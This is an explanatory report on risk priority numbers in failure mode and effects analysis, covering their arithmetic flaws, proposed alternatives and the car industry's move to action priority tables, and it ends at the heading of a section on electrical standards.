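# Risk priority numbers: which standards dropped or discouraged them, why, and what replaced them

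## How a risk priority number is calculated and why the arithmetic is disputed

Engineers use a risk priority number (RPN) to decide which possible failures of a product or process to deal with first. RPNs are part of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a structured review that lists how each part or step can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. A team of experts rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how hard the failure is to detect. On those scales, multiplying the three ratings gives a number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works from the highest number down.

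Factories, hospitals and software teams have used the number for decades, and engineers and statisticians have objected to its arithmetic since at least the 1990s. In 2019, a handbook published jointly by the American and German car industries replaced the number with a table of priorities. Other standards made it optional, and some fields kept it while admitting its faults. Nuclear engineers never relied on it because they calculate probabilities instead. "Deprecated" therefore doesn't describe every case. The strength of each sector's reasons depends on what the number does and where it goes wrong.

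### One row of a worksheet

An FMEA team fills in a worksheet row by row. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reprints part of a worksheet for a vehicle's cooling fan. One row covers the motor, which must drive the fans and hold them in position inside a shroud. The failure mode, or the way the part fails, is vibration from an unbalanced fan. Its effects are noise and extra wear on the motor, and its cause is a centre of gravity off the axis of rotation. The row also lists design measures and checks meant to prevent or reveal the problem, such as a lightweight fan and vibration tests on vehicles.

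Then come the ratings. This row has a severity of 5, which on the scale in the paper means that the customer feels some dissatisfaction. An 8 on that scale is a product that no longer works but is safe, and only 9 and 10 stand for hazards. The occurrence rating, also 5, comes from a scale that runs from "failure unlikely" at 1 to "failure almost certain" at 10. The detection rating is a score for how likely current controls are to miss the failure, so it runs against intuition: 1 means that a proven method will catch the problem early, and 10 means that nobody knows how to catch it. Here it is 4. The formula does the rest:

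RPN = severity × occurrence × detection = 5 × 5 × 4 = 100

The worksheet has three more rows for the same motor. Sorted by RPN, the four look like this:

| Failure mode of the fan motor | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted at the wrong angle, so that the plant cannot complete assembly | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Fan vibrates because it is out of balance | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
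| Motor burns out | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Motor sits off-centre or crooked in the shroud | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

The most severe of the four failures ranks last. That may be sensible, because the failure is rare and fairly easy to catch, but the ranking results from the multiplication rather than a decision by the team.

Some teams rank the failure modes by RPN and start with the highest. Others set an action threshold. If the threshold is 100, for example, every failure mode above 100 needs a corrective action, but the vibrating fan, at exactly 100, does not. After the action, the team rates the failure mode again and looks for a lower RPN. Franceschini and Galetto also describe a mixed policy, under which a team examines every failure mode with an RPN above 500 or a severity above 9. Thresholds were popular with car makers and their suppliers, though the industry's guidance later discouraged them.

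FMEA is older than the RPN. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) recounts that the United States government issued a military procedure for FMEA, MIL-P-1629, in 1949 and updated it in 1980. An FMEA with an added step that ranks the failure modes by criticality is called FMECA. In the military version of that step, analysts calculated a criticality number from failure rates. The three ratings and their product came from the car industry, which adopted FMEA in the 1970s. The statistician Donald Wheeler encountered the method in Six Sigma, a family of quality-improvement programmes, where managers used the RPN to choose which problem to work on next. Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of slides, adapts the method to software defects in weapon systems by defining severity as the threat to mission success and including recovery time in occurrence.

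### Two failures that both score 240

Levinson (2020), in Quality Digest, compares a lethal failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with a nuisance failure rated 3, 8 and 10 on the same scales. Multiplying the three ratings gives both failures the same risk priority number, 240.

10 × 8 × 3 = 240

3 × 8 × 10 = 240

Both causes occur often. Inspection catches nearly every unit with the lethal fault, but one that slips through can kill the customer. Many units with the nuisance fault reach customers, who are at worst annoyed. The two faults have the same RPN, so a manager with the money to fix only one can't use it to choose between them.

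*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) gives a similar pair, both scoring 360 on the rating tables of the car industry's FMEA manual. One is a dangerous fault that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and that the design process has a moderately high chance of catching. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but that nobody can catch at the design stage. The maximum score is 1,000, but 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings score below 360, so a team would see both faults side by side near the top of its list.

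### Multiplying ranks

The deepest objection is that severity, occurrence and detection ratings are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels but not the distance or ratio between them. On the severity scale of the cooling-fan example, a one-point increase from 3 to 4 takes the customer from slight annoyance to a minor nuisance, while a one-point increase from 8 to 9 takes the product from broken but safe to possibly dangerous. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that the severity scale combines four different kinds of effect (annoyance, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions, loss of safety) and numbers them consecutively.

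According to Wheeler, addition and subtraction make sense only if the distance between neighbouring levels is constant, as it is between degrees on a thermometer. Multiplication and division also need a true zero. Fahrenheit temperatures have even spacing but an arbitrary zero, so 60° plus 10° is 70°, but 60° is not three quarters as hot as 80°. Wheeler calls the product of three FMEA ratings "nonsense squared" because the ratings have neither even spacing nor a true zero.

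The objection applies to occurrence too, even though a failure can have a measurable frequency. The older car-industry manuals printed frequencies beside the ratings. According to Levinson, a failure in at least half of all units earned a 10, and a failure in at most one unit in 1.5 million earned a 1. From the bottom of that scale to the top, the frequency rises about 750,000 times but the rating rises only ten times. Multiplying by the rating therefore greatly understates how much more often common failures happen than very rare ones.

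If every level stood for a fixed factor, the ratings would behave like exponents and should be added. Suppose that each step on the frequency and severity scales represents a tenfold increase. A scenario rated 1 and 8 then carries a risk of 10 to the power 9 in some unit, and one rated 2 and 4 carries 10 to the power 6. Both products are 8, although the first risk is a thousand times the second. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, reports a discrepancy of almost that size from scales of the kind that appear in real standards. Braband requires only that similar risks get the same score and that risks with the same score be similar. Multiplying the ratings violates both requirements. This reasoning led to an alternative RPN that uses logarithmic scales and adds the ratings.

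There is a simple way to test whether a ranking really rests on what the experts said. On an ordinal scale only the order of the labels carries information, so a change of labels that keeps the order should change no conclusion. Compare a failure mode rated (8, 3, 3), in the order severity, occurrence, detection, with another rated (4, 4, 4):

8 × 3 × 3 = 72

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The more severe failure comes first. A new version of the severity scale could change the label 8 to 7 and lower the label of the level below it to 6.5 to make room. The descriptions and their order would stay the same, and the experts would choose the same descriptions as before.

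7 × 3 × 3 = 63

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Changing one label on the rating scale reversed the ranking, although nothing about either failure changed. When an organisation compares failures by RPN, the result therefore depends partly on which numbers somebody chose as labels when drawing up the scale.

Bowles, a reliability engineer, made the technical case against RPNs at a conference in 2003. The journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), describes the method as well documented and easy to apply but "seriously flawed". The first problem it lists is the use of ordinal ranks as quantities. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a proton-therapy document, relies on RPNs but acknowledges that phrases such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity on these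 scales. It also concludes that averaging several experts' ratings is not justified, a point many FMEA teams overlook.

### Gaps, ties and trade-offs

Set the theory of scales aside and treat the ratings as ordinary numbers. The product still behaves oddly.

An RPN can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000. It can't be a prime number above 10 or a multiple of one. The gaps between possible values widen towards the top of the scale. The next possible value below 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) is 900 (10 × 10 × 9), so a single step down counts as an improvement of 100, while a single step down from 81 to 80 counts as an improvement of 1. The difference between two RPNs is therefore a bad measure of how much a corrective action achieved.

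Since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values, ties are common. As many as 24 combinations give the same number (this happens at 60, 72 and 120), while a few numbers, such as 1,000, come from only one. Coarser scales do not help. A client of Wheeler's switched to four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, which gave 64 combinations but only 16 values. Ties can be even more common in real worksheets, because experts avoid the ends of a scale. *Economic impact failure mode and effects analysis*, a thesis on replacing the RPN, reproduces Chen and Yeh's analysis of a semiconductor wafer process, in which 28 entries share 12 RPNs, all between 30 and 84.

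The formula treats severity, occurrence and detection as equally important and fully interchangeable, which is why the lethal failure and the nuisance failure both scored 240. Equal weighting seems to be the most common objection among specialists. The thesis cites a review by Liu and colleagues of 75 papers on alternatives to the RPN. The criticism that the formula ignores the relative importance of the three factors appeared in 45 of them, and objections to the multiplication itself appeared in only 14.

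A good detection rating can move a deadly failure far down the list. One that is almost certain to happen, but that a proven test catches, scores 10 × 10 × 1 = 100, so it ranks below a failure rated 5 in every respect, which scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Krisper objects that a good detection rating lowers the RPN without reducing the hazard. This is only partly right, because fewer people get hurt if inspection stops faulty units before they leave the factory, and a measure of risk should reflect that. But the size of the reduction has no basis, because changing the detection rating from 10 to 1 always divides the RPN by ten, whether the new test misses one faulty unit in five or one in a million.

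Small changes in the ratings can also have large and uneven effects. Raising a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and raising it from 9 to 10 adds about 11 per cent. The thesis has a neat illustration with two failure modes that both start at 81, one rated (9, 1, 9) and the other (9, 3, 3). Let the team revise both in exactly the same way, with severity down one, occurrence up one and detection down one:

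8 × 2 × 8 = 128

8 × 4 × 2 = 64

After identical revisions, one failure mode has twice the RPN of the other. Experts routinely differ by one point when choosing between descriptions such as "few failures likely" and "occasional failures likely", so much of the ranking on a typical worksheet may be noise.

### Expected cost

*Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, a 2004 paper by Stanford University engineers Kmenta and Ishii, proposes replacing the ratings with estimates of probability and cost. It describes each failure as a scenario, a chain of events from a cause to its final consequences, and estimates both quantities for each scenario. Probability and cost both have a true zero and even spacing, so multiplying them is valid and gives an expected cost in money. A scenario can also follow a fault across system levels and life phases, whereas a conventional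 FMEA has separate worksheets for each, and the same component fault may appear in several of them under different names.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the two faults scoring 240 each arise in one unit in 20. Inspection misses one in a hundred units with the lethal fault and every unit with the nuisance fault. A lethal failure costs $10 million, and an annoyed customer costs $50.

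Lethal failure: 0.05 × 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $5,000 per unit

Nuisance failure: 0.05 × 1 × $50 = $2.50 per unit

The tie has become a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Detection still counts, and it counts by the fraction of faults that get through.

Flaig also argues for a method that takes economic loss into account, and the thesis on economic impact builds a decision procedure on expected cost, including rules for when a corrective action is worth its price. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to put a sum of money on an injury, and the ranking of dangerous failures against merely expensive ones depends entirely on that sum. In a reply under Wheeler's column, Levinson suggested a very high penalty cost for anything that threatens life, and admitted that exact quantification is much easier in theory than in practice. As a fallback, Levinson suggested stating an optimistic, a likely and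 a pessimistic figure. This is sound advice, but a design team may not have the information it requires when the product exists only as drawings, which is when an FMEA is most useful.

### Repairs that keep the ratings

Other critics keep the expert ratings but combine them differently. In the simplest proposal, Wheeler writes the three ratings side by side as the digits of a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and sorts the codes from high to low. Wheeler recommends five levels per scale, so each of the 125 possible combinations gets its own code. With ten levels, numbered 0 to 9 so that each fits one digit, the lethal failure becomes 972 and the nuisance failure becomes 279.

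The code uses only the order of the ratings, so it passes the relabelling test, but it always ranks the more severe failure higher, however small the difference in severity. A reader commenting on Wheeler's column asked whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code puts 811 first, although that failure hardly ever happens and is easy to catch, while the one at 799 is nearly as severe, happens all the time and gets past every check. Somebody may want that ranking for failures that kill, but it is harder to defend when the difference in severity is between two grades of customer annoyance.

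Franceschini and Galetto offer a more flexible method from the theory of multi-criteria decisions. The team rates each failure mode as usual, and it also rates how important each of the three factors is, on a ten-level scale of the same kind. The calculation then uses only comparisons. For each factor, take the importance and reverse it, so that level 10 becomes level 1, level 9 becomes level 2 and so on. Keep the higher of that reversed importance and the failure's own rating. The lowest of the three results is the failure's priority code. In symbols, with g for a rating and I for its importance:

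priority code = min over the three factors of max(11 − I, g)

An unimportant factor has a high reversed importance, which can never be the lowest of the three, so the factor does not affect the result. For the cooling fan, the method reorders the list according to which factors the team considers important. When severity has the highest importance, occurrence a middling one and detection the lowest, the crooked motor that came last by RPN comes first after a tie-break. When detection matters most and severity least, the burnt-out motor comes first.

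When all three factors have equal top importance, the code is the lowest rating, so the two failures with an RPN of 240 both get a 3, and the paper's tie-break does not separate them either. When severity has an importance of 10, occurrence 5 and detection 1, the lethal failure gets an 8 and the nuisance failure stays at 3. The method separates them here because the team has stated that severity matters more. Like the RPN, the method assumes that a given level means the same degree of danger on all the scales, as Franceschini and Galetto acknowledge. Otherwise, it makes no sense to take the lower of a severity of 5 and an occurrence of 6.

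Fuzzy logic is by far the most popular academic repair. An early example is *Fuzzy criticality assessment model for failure modes and effects analysis* (2003), which was tested on a flour mill. *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers are still publishing new ways to repair the number. A fuzzy method typically starts by converting ratings into overlapping categories, so that a severity of 7 may count as partly "moderate" and partly "high". It then applies rules to these categories, such as "if severity is high, occurrence moderate and detection poor, the risk is high". Finally, it combines the results of all the rules that apply, weighted by how fully each one applies, into a single number for ranking. In a fishing vessel study summarised in the thesis, Pillay and Wang wrote 125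 such rules and merged them into 35.

Fuzzy scoring does solve some problems. A team no longer has to choose between a 6 and a 7 when it can't tell which is right. The rules can give severity more weight, and ties largely disappear. In the wafer process, where 28 entries shared 12 RPNs, Chen and Yeh's fuzzy method produced 28 different scores. But removing ties doesn't make a ranking correct. Several of those entries had identical ratings (6, 3, 4) and received fuzzy scores from about 109 to 230. The method had replaced the occurrence rating with a measurement of how well each process stays within its tolerances, and most of the spread probably comes from that new information rather than from the fuzzy logic. The boundaries between the rating words and the rules for combining them are still expert opinion, and they are harder for an outsider to inspect. On the fishing vessel, the ordinary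 RPN, the fuzzy version and a third method agreed on the top three failure modes.

### The number as a prompt for discussion

Practitioners reply, with some justification, that the product was never meant as a measurement. Levinson wrote in 2011 that the RPN is an aid to engineering judgment, not a replacement for it, and that any failure that threatens life demands attention whatever its score. Levinson's later article confirms that the older car-industry method required such attention for severities of 9 and 10. Jim Venes, another reader commenting on Wheeler's column, complained that arguments over scoring distract teams from describing failure modes, causes and controls well. No formula can make up for vague descriptions. Tom Hopper, who worked in product development, described a compromise that leaves the customer's paperwork unchanged, in which teams sort failures into three classes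 by severity and use the RPN only within each class.

Wheeler accepts part of this. He considers the three rankings the essence of the method and thinks going through them before production starts is better than doing nothing. The critics also argue from the properties of scales and rarely from evidence about products. Nobody in this dispute has shown that companies that use RPNs build more dangerous products than companies that don't.

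Still, the defence only covers teams that behave as it describes. A worksheet may have hundreds of rows, and a team that sorts them by RPN and starts at the top may run out of time before reaching the rest. A threshold has the same effect with less discussion, since rows below it need no action. In both cases the RPN determines which failures the team discusses. Overriding the RPN by rule whenever a life is at stake means conceding the main point, because the RPN is then not used for the decisions where a wrong order would do the most harm.

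### Risk matrices have some of the same faults

Several sectors that avoid the RPN use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each pair of likelihood and severity categories. RPNs and numbered matrices are both semi-quantitative methods, which use scores or classes in place of calculated probabilities. The people who design a matrix can fill in each cell by judgment instead of multiplying scores, so they can mark every combination that involves a death as high. A matrix also has no detection score, so a good inspection cannot directly lower the risk level of a deadly effect.

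A risk matrix, however, groups very different risks into a few categories. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats Cox's example, which uses the matrix in MIL-STD-882C, an American military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the first is rated medium because each spill is negligible in severity, while the second is rated high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

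A risk matrix ranks events worst when the more severe ones are less likely. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a four-cell matrix divides each at 0.5. It rates the risk low if both are in the lower half, medium if one is in the upper half and high if both are. Now suppose that in some field the two always add up to 0.75. An event with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. An event with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, but its risk is 0.065. In that field, every event rated medium carries less risk than any event rated low. Tossing a coin would give a better ranking, which is what Cox means in calling matrices "worse than useless" for risks of this kind. Many situations combine frequent small troubles with rare large ones, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes.

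Cox advises using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgments built into them, rather than abandoning them. In that one respect a matrix is better than an RPN, because anyone who thinks a cell has the wrong colour can point to it and argue, whereas the multiplication in an RPN hides the judgments behind it.

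## Car manufacturing: action priority tables in place of the number

The joint car-industry handbook of 2019 replaced the RPN with a table that assigns an action priority (AP) of high, medium or low to each combination of severity, occurrence and detection ratings. The change followed a decade of official advice against one use of the RPN, which was to set a threshold above which action is required. The change is incomplete because the American engineering standard for FMEA lets companies choose either method.

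### Thresholds in supplier contracts

Carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers and ask for FMEAs before approving a part. Customers want a quick way to check that a supplier has done enough, and some made an RPN threshold compulsory, according to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). The quality consultant Stamatis recommended a threshold of 100 in 2003.

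When an RPN has to meet a threshold, the easiest way to meet it may be to change a rating. Suppose a customer accepts RPNs up to 100, and a failure mode is rated 5 on all three scales, for an RPN of 125. The team could redesign the part, or it could decide that its inspection deserves a 4 for detection instead of a 5, which lowers the RPN to 100. The team can do this without lying, because either rating may be defensible. The customer sees only the final ratings and can't tell whether the team redesigned the part or just changed the detection rating.

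Even with honest ratings, a threshold pushes work towards inspection. Severity rarely changes, because a better process or test doesn't make the consequences of a failure milder. Barsalou describes an exception in which a university planning new housing rated the risk of high renovation costs at 7 × 8 × 10 = 560, then switched to interior rooms with layouts that are easy to change. That cut the severity to 3 and the RPN to 210, still above a threshold of 100.

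Suppliers can seldom change the whole concept like this, which leaves occurrence and detection, and an extra inspection is usually quicker to arrange than a new design. Better inspection alone can bring even the lethal failure that scored 240 (10 × 8 × 3) under the threshold:

10 × 8 × 1 = 80

The supplier has then met the customer's requirement, although the cause of the failure is as common as before.

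### Advice against thresholds in 2008 and 2009

Chrysler, Ford and General Motors had shared an FMEA manual for their suppliers since 1993. Their trade body, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), distributes it. The fourth edition, AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), suggests in its summary of changes that teams should not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk, and it calls RPN thresholds "a practice that is not recommended".

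The manual still kept the RPN. An appendix offers alternatives, one of which multiplies severity by occurrence and leaves out detection. The two failures that both scored 240 would then get different scores, 10 × 8 = 80 for the lethal one and 3 × 8 = 24 for the nuisance. Barsalou objects that this product still weights severity and occurrence equally and omits detection. According to its foreword, the manual does not define requirements, so customers could keep demanding a threshold.

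SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for vehicles, made a similar change in January 2009. Its FMEA standard, J1739, contains both binding requirements and recommendations, and a company that departs from it needs a documented reason and its customer's agreement. The official rationale for the 2009 edition, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in Design (Design FMEA)*, cites a need for "a change in thinking about the use of the Risk Priority Number". The edition gives less emphasis to the threshold as the main factor in deciding where to act. The industry discouraged the threshold in both documents but kept the number.

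### One handbook for two industries

The replacement grew out of an effort to simplify suppliers' paperwork. German carmakers had their own manual, from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA). Its method linked components, assemblies and complete systems in FMEA software, which gave a thorough analysis but, according to Barsalou, required an experienced moderator. The German and American manuals also had different rating tables, so a company that sold the same part to carmakers in both countries might need two FMEAs for it, with different ratings for the same failure.

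The brochure *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, from VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), says AIAG and VDA at first meant only to align the rating tables but then decided to merge the rest as well. They published a draft in November 2017 and planned for it to take effect in September 2018. In *Sechs Schritte zur Fehlervermeidung*, Kymal and Gruska (2018) reported an exceptionally high number of comments and could not predict how much of the draft would change. Gruska had helped to write the 2008 manual.

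The joint handbook appeared in June 2019. AIAG (2019) announced that it contained action priority tables "to replace RPN", and the German brochure describes the change in the same terms. The handbook divides an FMEA into seven steps, from planning to documenting the results. Teams assign action priorities in the fifth step, risk analysis.

*Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) gives the reasons for the change. The RPN weights its three factors equally, whereas the new method puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection, because the purpose of FMEA is to prevent failures and not merely to catch them. The new method also gives suppliers one system for all their customers. The objection to multiplying ordinal ratings is not among these reasons, but it does not apply to the table, because looking up a cell uses only the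 order of the ratings.

### Reading the table

An FMEA team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, on revised scales. It then looks up the priority in a table that divides severity into five bands (9–10, 7–8, 4–6, 2–3 and 1). The team finds the severity band first, then the occurrence band within it, then the detection band within that.

Anackovski and colleagues reprint the whole table, and Barsalou condenses it into a grid. Each version has a misprint, so they disagree in two places, and the correct entry in both is medium. With those corrections, the table reduces to the following, where every combination not shown is low:

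| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 7–8 | 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 7–8 | 6–7 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 7–8 | 4–5 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| 7–8 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
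| 4–6 | 8–10 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4–6 | 4–5 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 2–3 | 8–10 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The lethal failure (10, 8, 3) is in the first row, where every entry is high, so its detection rating makes no difference. The nuisance failure (3, 8, 10) is in the last row and gets a medium, so the two no longer tie as they did at 240. The supplier can't lower the lethal failure's priority by improving inspection, so its team has to make the cause rarer. If the team reduces occurrence from 8 to 3 and leaves the inspection as it is, the priority falls to low.

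Barsalou gives three failures that all have an RPN of 100, but the one rated (10, 5, 2) has a high action priority, the one rated (2, 10, 5) a medium one and the one rated (5, 2, 10) a low one. The deadly failure that a proven test catches (10, 10, 1) has a lower RPN than the failure rated 5 in every respect, but the table gives the deadly failure a high priority and the other a low one.

The table makes less difference on the cooling-fan worksheet. The motor mounted at the wrong angle (6, 6, 3) has medium priority, and the other three failures have low priority. A risk priority number threshold of 100 would have picked out the same failure. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from an older scale.

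### What each priority obliges a team to do

For a high priority, the team needs to find an action that improves prevention or detection, or justify in writing why the current controls are adequate. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other, but the company has more discretion. For a low priority, action is optional. Anackovski and colleagues add that management should at least review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and a high or medium priority.

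A team can therefore respond to a high priority without changing the product, if it writes down a reason. This is more flexible than a threshold, and how strict it is depends on who reads the reason. According to the foreword on VDA's shop page, the handbook is a guide that does not define requirements, so any obligation comes from the customer's contract. The older American manual was also a guide of this kind.

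Anackovski and colleagues stress that the three priorities rank the need for action, not the risk. A failure that can kill may have a low priority if every reasonable precaution is already in place, because there is little left to do. A manager could mistake that low priority for low risk.

The temptation to adjust a rating also remains, but only where the change would move a failure into a different priority band. A failure rated 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection has high priority, but lowering the detection rating to 6 makes it medium. The wording of the scales matters just as much. In June 2020, AIAG & VDA (2020) issued ten pages of corrections to the English edition, one of which changed the severity scale for manufacturing processes. A chronic health risk to factory workers had been rated 8, and only an acute risk was rated 10. The correction made any health risk to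 those workers a 10. For a chronic risk rated 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, this change alone raises the priority from medium to high.

### A count of all 1,000 combinations

Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 318 are high, 214 are medium and 468 are low. The high ones show how much weight each factor has:

| Factor | High priorities out of 100 when the rating is 1 | High priorities out of 100 when the rating is 10 |
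|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0 | 76 |
| Occurrence | 0 | 58 |
| Detection | 16 | 41 |

The three rows would all have the same RPN. Detection still counts in the table, but it can no longer cancel out severity and occurrence.

Barsalou compared action priorities with a threshold that required action at an RPN of 100 or more. The comparison used 10,000 software-generated sets of ratings, with every value from 1 to 10 equally common. The threshold required action on 5,141 sets, while 3,199 sets had a high action priority and 5,275 had a high or medium one. Barsalou concludes that a company can reduce its efforts if it acts only on high priorities, but that the number of actions stays about the same if it also acts on medium ones.

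The simulation matches a direct count of the combinations (513 at or above the threshold, 318 high, 532 high or medium), so its statistical tests add little. It uses no data from real failures, and Barsalou acknowledges that the mix of ratings varies between companies. A brake maker will have more severe failures than a floor mat maker, and therefore more high priorities. The saving also depends on leaving medium priorities alone, but the handbook recommends acting on them or justifying the current controls.

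The table also changes which failures need action. At an RPN threshold of 100, 55 combinations that are low priority in the table would need action, and 52 of them have a severity of 6 or less. The most extreme is (3, 7, 10), a minor nuisance with an RPN of 210. Another 21 combinations are high priority in the table even though their RPN is below 100, and all of them have a severity of 7 or more. The handbook was meant to bring about this shift towards severe failures.

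The other three of the 55 are harder to defend. The first is a potentially lethal failure with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 4. Its RPN is 120, so the old threshold would have required action, but its action priority is low and management need not review it. With a detection of 7, the same failure would have a high priority, so better inspection alone can take it from high to low, which is exactly what critics disliked about the RPN. The second case has a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 4. The third has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 1 and a detection of 10. There is a good defense of its low priority, because an occurrence of 1 can mean that the cause cannot happen, which leaves nothing to detect.

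The bands also produce some odd rankings. A failure rated (7, 8, 1) is high priority with an RPN of 56, while one rated (6, 7, 10) is only medium with an RPN of 420. The first is slightly more severe and slightly more common, but a proven check catches it, and nothing catches the second. Any method that sorts failures into categories, including a simple threshold, can produce odd results at its boundaries. A more serious problem is that the table treats severities of 9 and 10 alike. Anackovski and colleagues explain that on the new scale a 10 means danger to life and a 9 means a breach of regulations. A failing brake and a missing legal label can therefore have the same priority.

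The table also doesn't rank the items it rates as high priority. If a worksheet has 60 of them, the team must rank them itself, for example by putting those that endanger life first. This drawback is acceptable because the finer ranking that RPNs give means little.

### Faults on the road and the ISO 26262 standard

An ordinary design FMEA rates the chance of catching a fault before production starts. Modern cars also check themselves for faults while being driven, and the 2019 handbook added a supplement for this, FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). It keeps the severity rating but replaces occurrence with frequency, which rates how often the fault arises in use, and detection with monitoring, which rates how reliably the car or its driver notices the fault and responds in time. The supplement has its own priority table. The 2020 corrections mention an entry in it for a severity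 of 9 alone, so it separates levels 9 and 10, which the main table merges.

"In time" means within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from the start of a malfunction to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose a faulty sensor could cause a dangerous steering movement after 200 milliseconds. If the electronics need 300 milliseconds to detect the fault and switch to a safe mode, monitoring gets the worst rating, 10, as if there were no monitoring. The first printing gave the wrong interval in this rule, and AIAG & VDA corrected it in 2020.

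The handbook refers engineers to ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, for help judging how effective the monitoring is. The standard addresses diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults that monitoring detects. It aims to protect people from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and it classifies hazards without using the RPN. Engineers begin with a dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, and classify three things. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the behaviour would be dangerous, and controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm.

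The three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. Severity runs up to 3, exposure up to 4 and controllability up to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. The standard uses a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough. Sudden full braking on a motorway might be 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D. The frequency of the fault is not an input, because the level determines how much engineers must do to prevent or control the fault.

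### What carmakers and standards require now

SAE International adopted action priority but kept the RPN as an option. Its *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) introduced action priority and the monitoring supplement into J1739, with content from the joint handbook. According to Barsalou, a team that follows this edition may use either the RPN or action priority. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) records that the society gave the standard "stabilized" status on 7 May 2026. SAE no longer reviews stabilized documents at regular intervals, so the choice may remain for some time.

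Software has also been slow to adopt action priority. In *Use Action Priority Number instead of Risk Priority Number*, Dahmke (2021) asked for the change in RAAML, a standard language for modelling risk analyses. The request was still open in March 2024.

Carmakers differ in whether they require their suppliers to use the joint approach. Rowzee (2020), in the sponsored article *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, reported that American and European carmakers had begun to require it within months of its publication. Ford began to accept the handbook's format on 30 September 2024, according to IATF Global Oversight (2024), an office of the task force behind the industry's quality management standard. According to Huf Group's *Ford Motor Company Customer-Specific Requirements* (2025), a parts maker's summary for its own suppliers, Ford's own FMEA handbook is the binding document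 and the joint format is a permitted alternative.

Ford also asks for a "reverse FMEA", which SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) describes as an exercise in which engineers and machine operators deliberately try to make bad parts and defeat the error-proofing on newly installed equipment. If they succeed, they have found a failure mode or a weak control that their worksheet missed. The exercise tests the judgments behind the ratings, which no scoring method does, however a company combines those ratings.

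Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, Peugeot and Fiat, replaced its divisions' separate rules with a single set in July 2025, as IATF Global Oversight (2025) announced. A summary of Stellantis requirements by the supplier SMR Automotive lists the "AIAG FMEA Handbook" as compulsory. This probably means the joint handbook, since AIAG called its older document a manual. Every safety characteristic must also have a severity of 10 in the process FMEA. In the action priority table, a severity of 10 gets a low priority only if occurrence is 1, or if occurrence is 2 or 3 and detection is 4 or lower.

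No second edition of the joint handbook had appeared by June 2026, although Barsalou's reference list mistakenly calls the 2019 version the second edition. VDA's shop page *PDF Download Service für Lizenznehmer* still offered the first edition in 2026. A list of current projects from VDA QMC (2026), dated 3 June, includes no revision of the handbook. It includes a proposed new volume on technical risk analysis for functions that depend on software, with a formal project application expected in the third quarter of 2026.

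## International electrical standards: an optional number and measured failure rates

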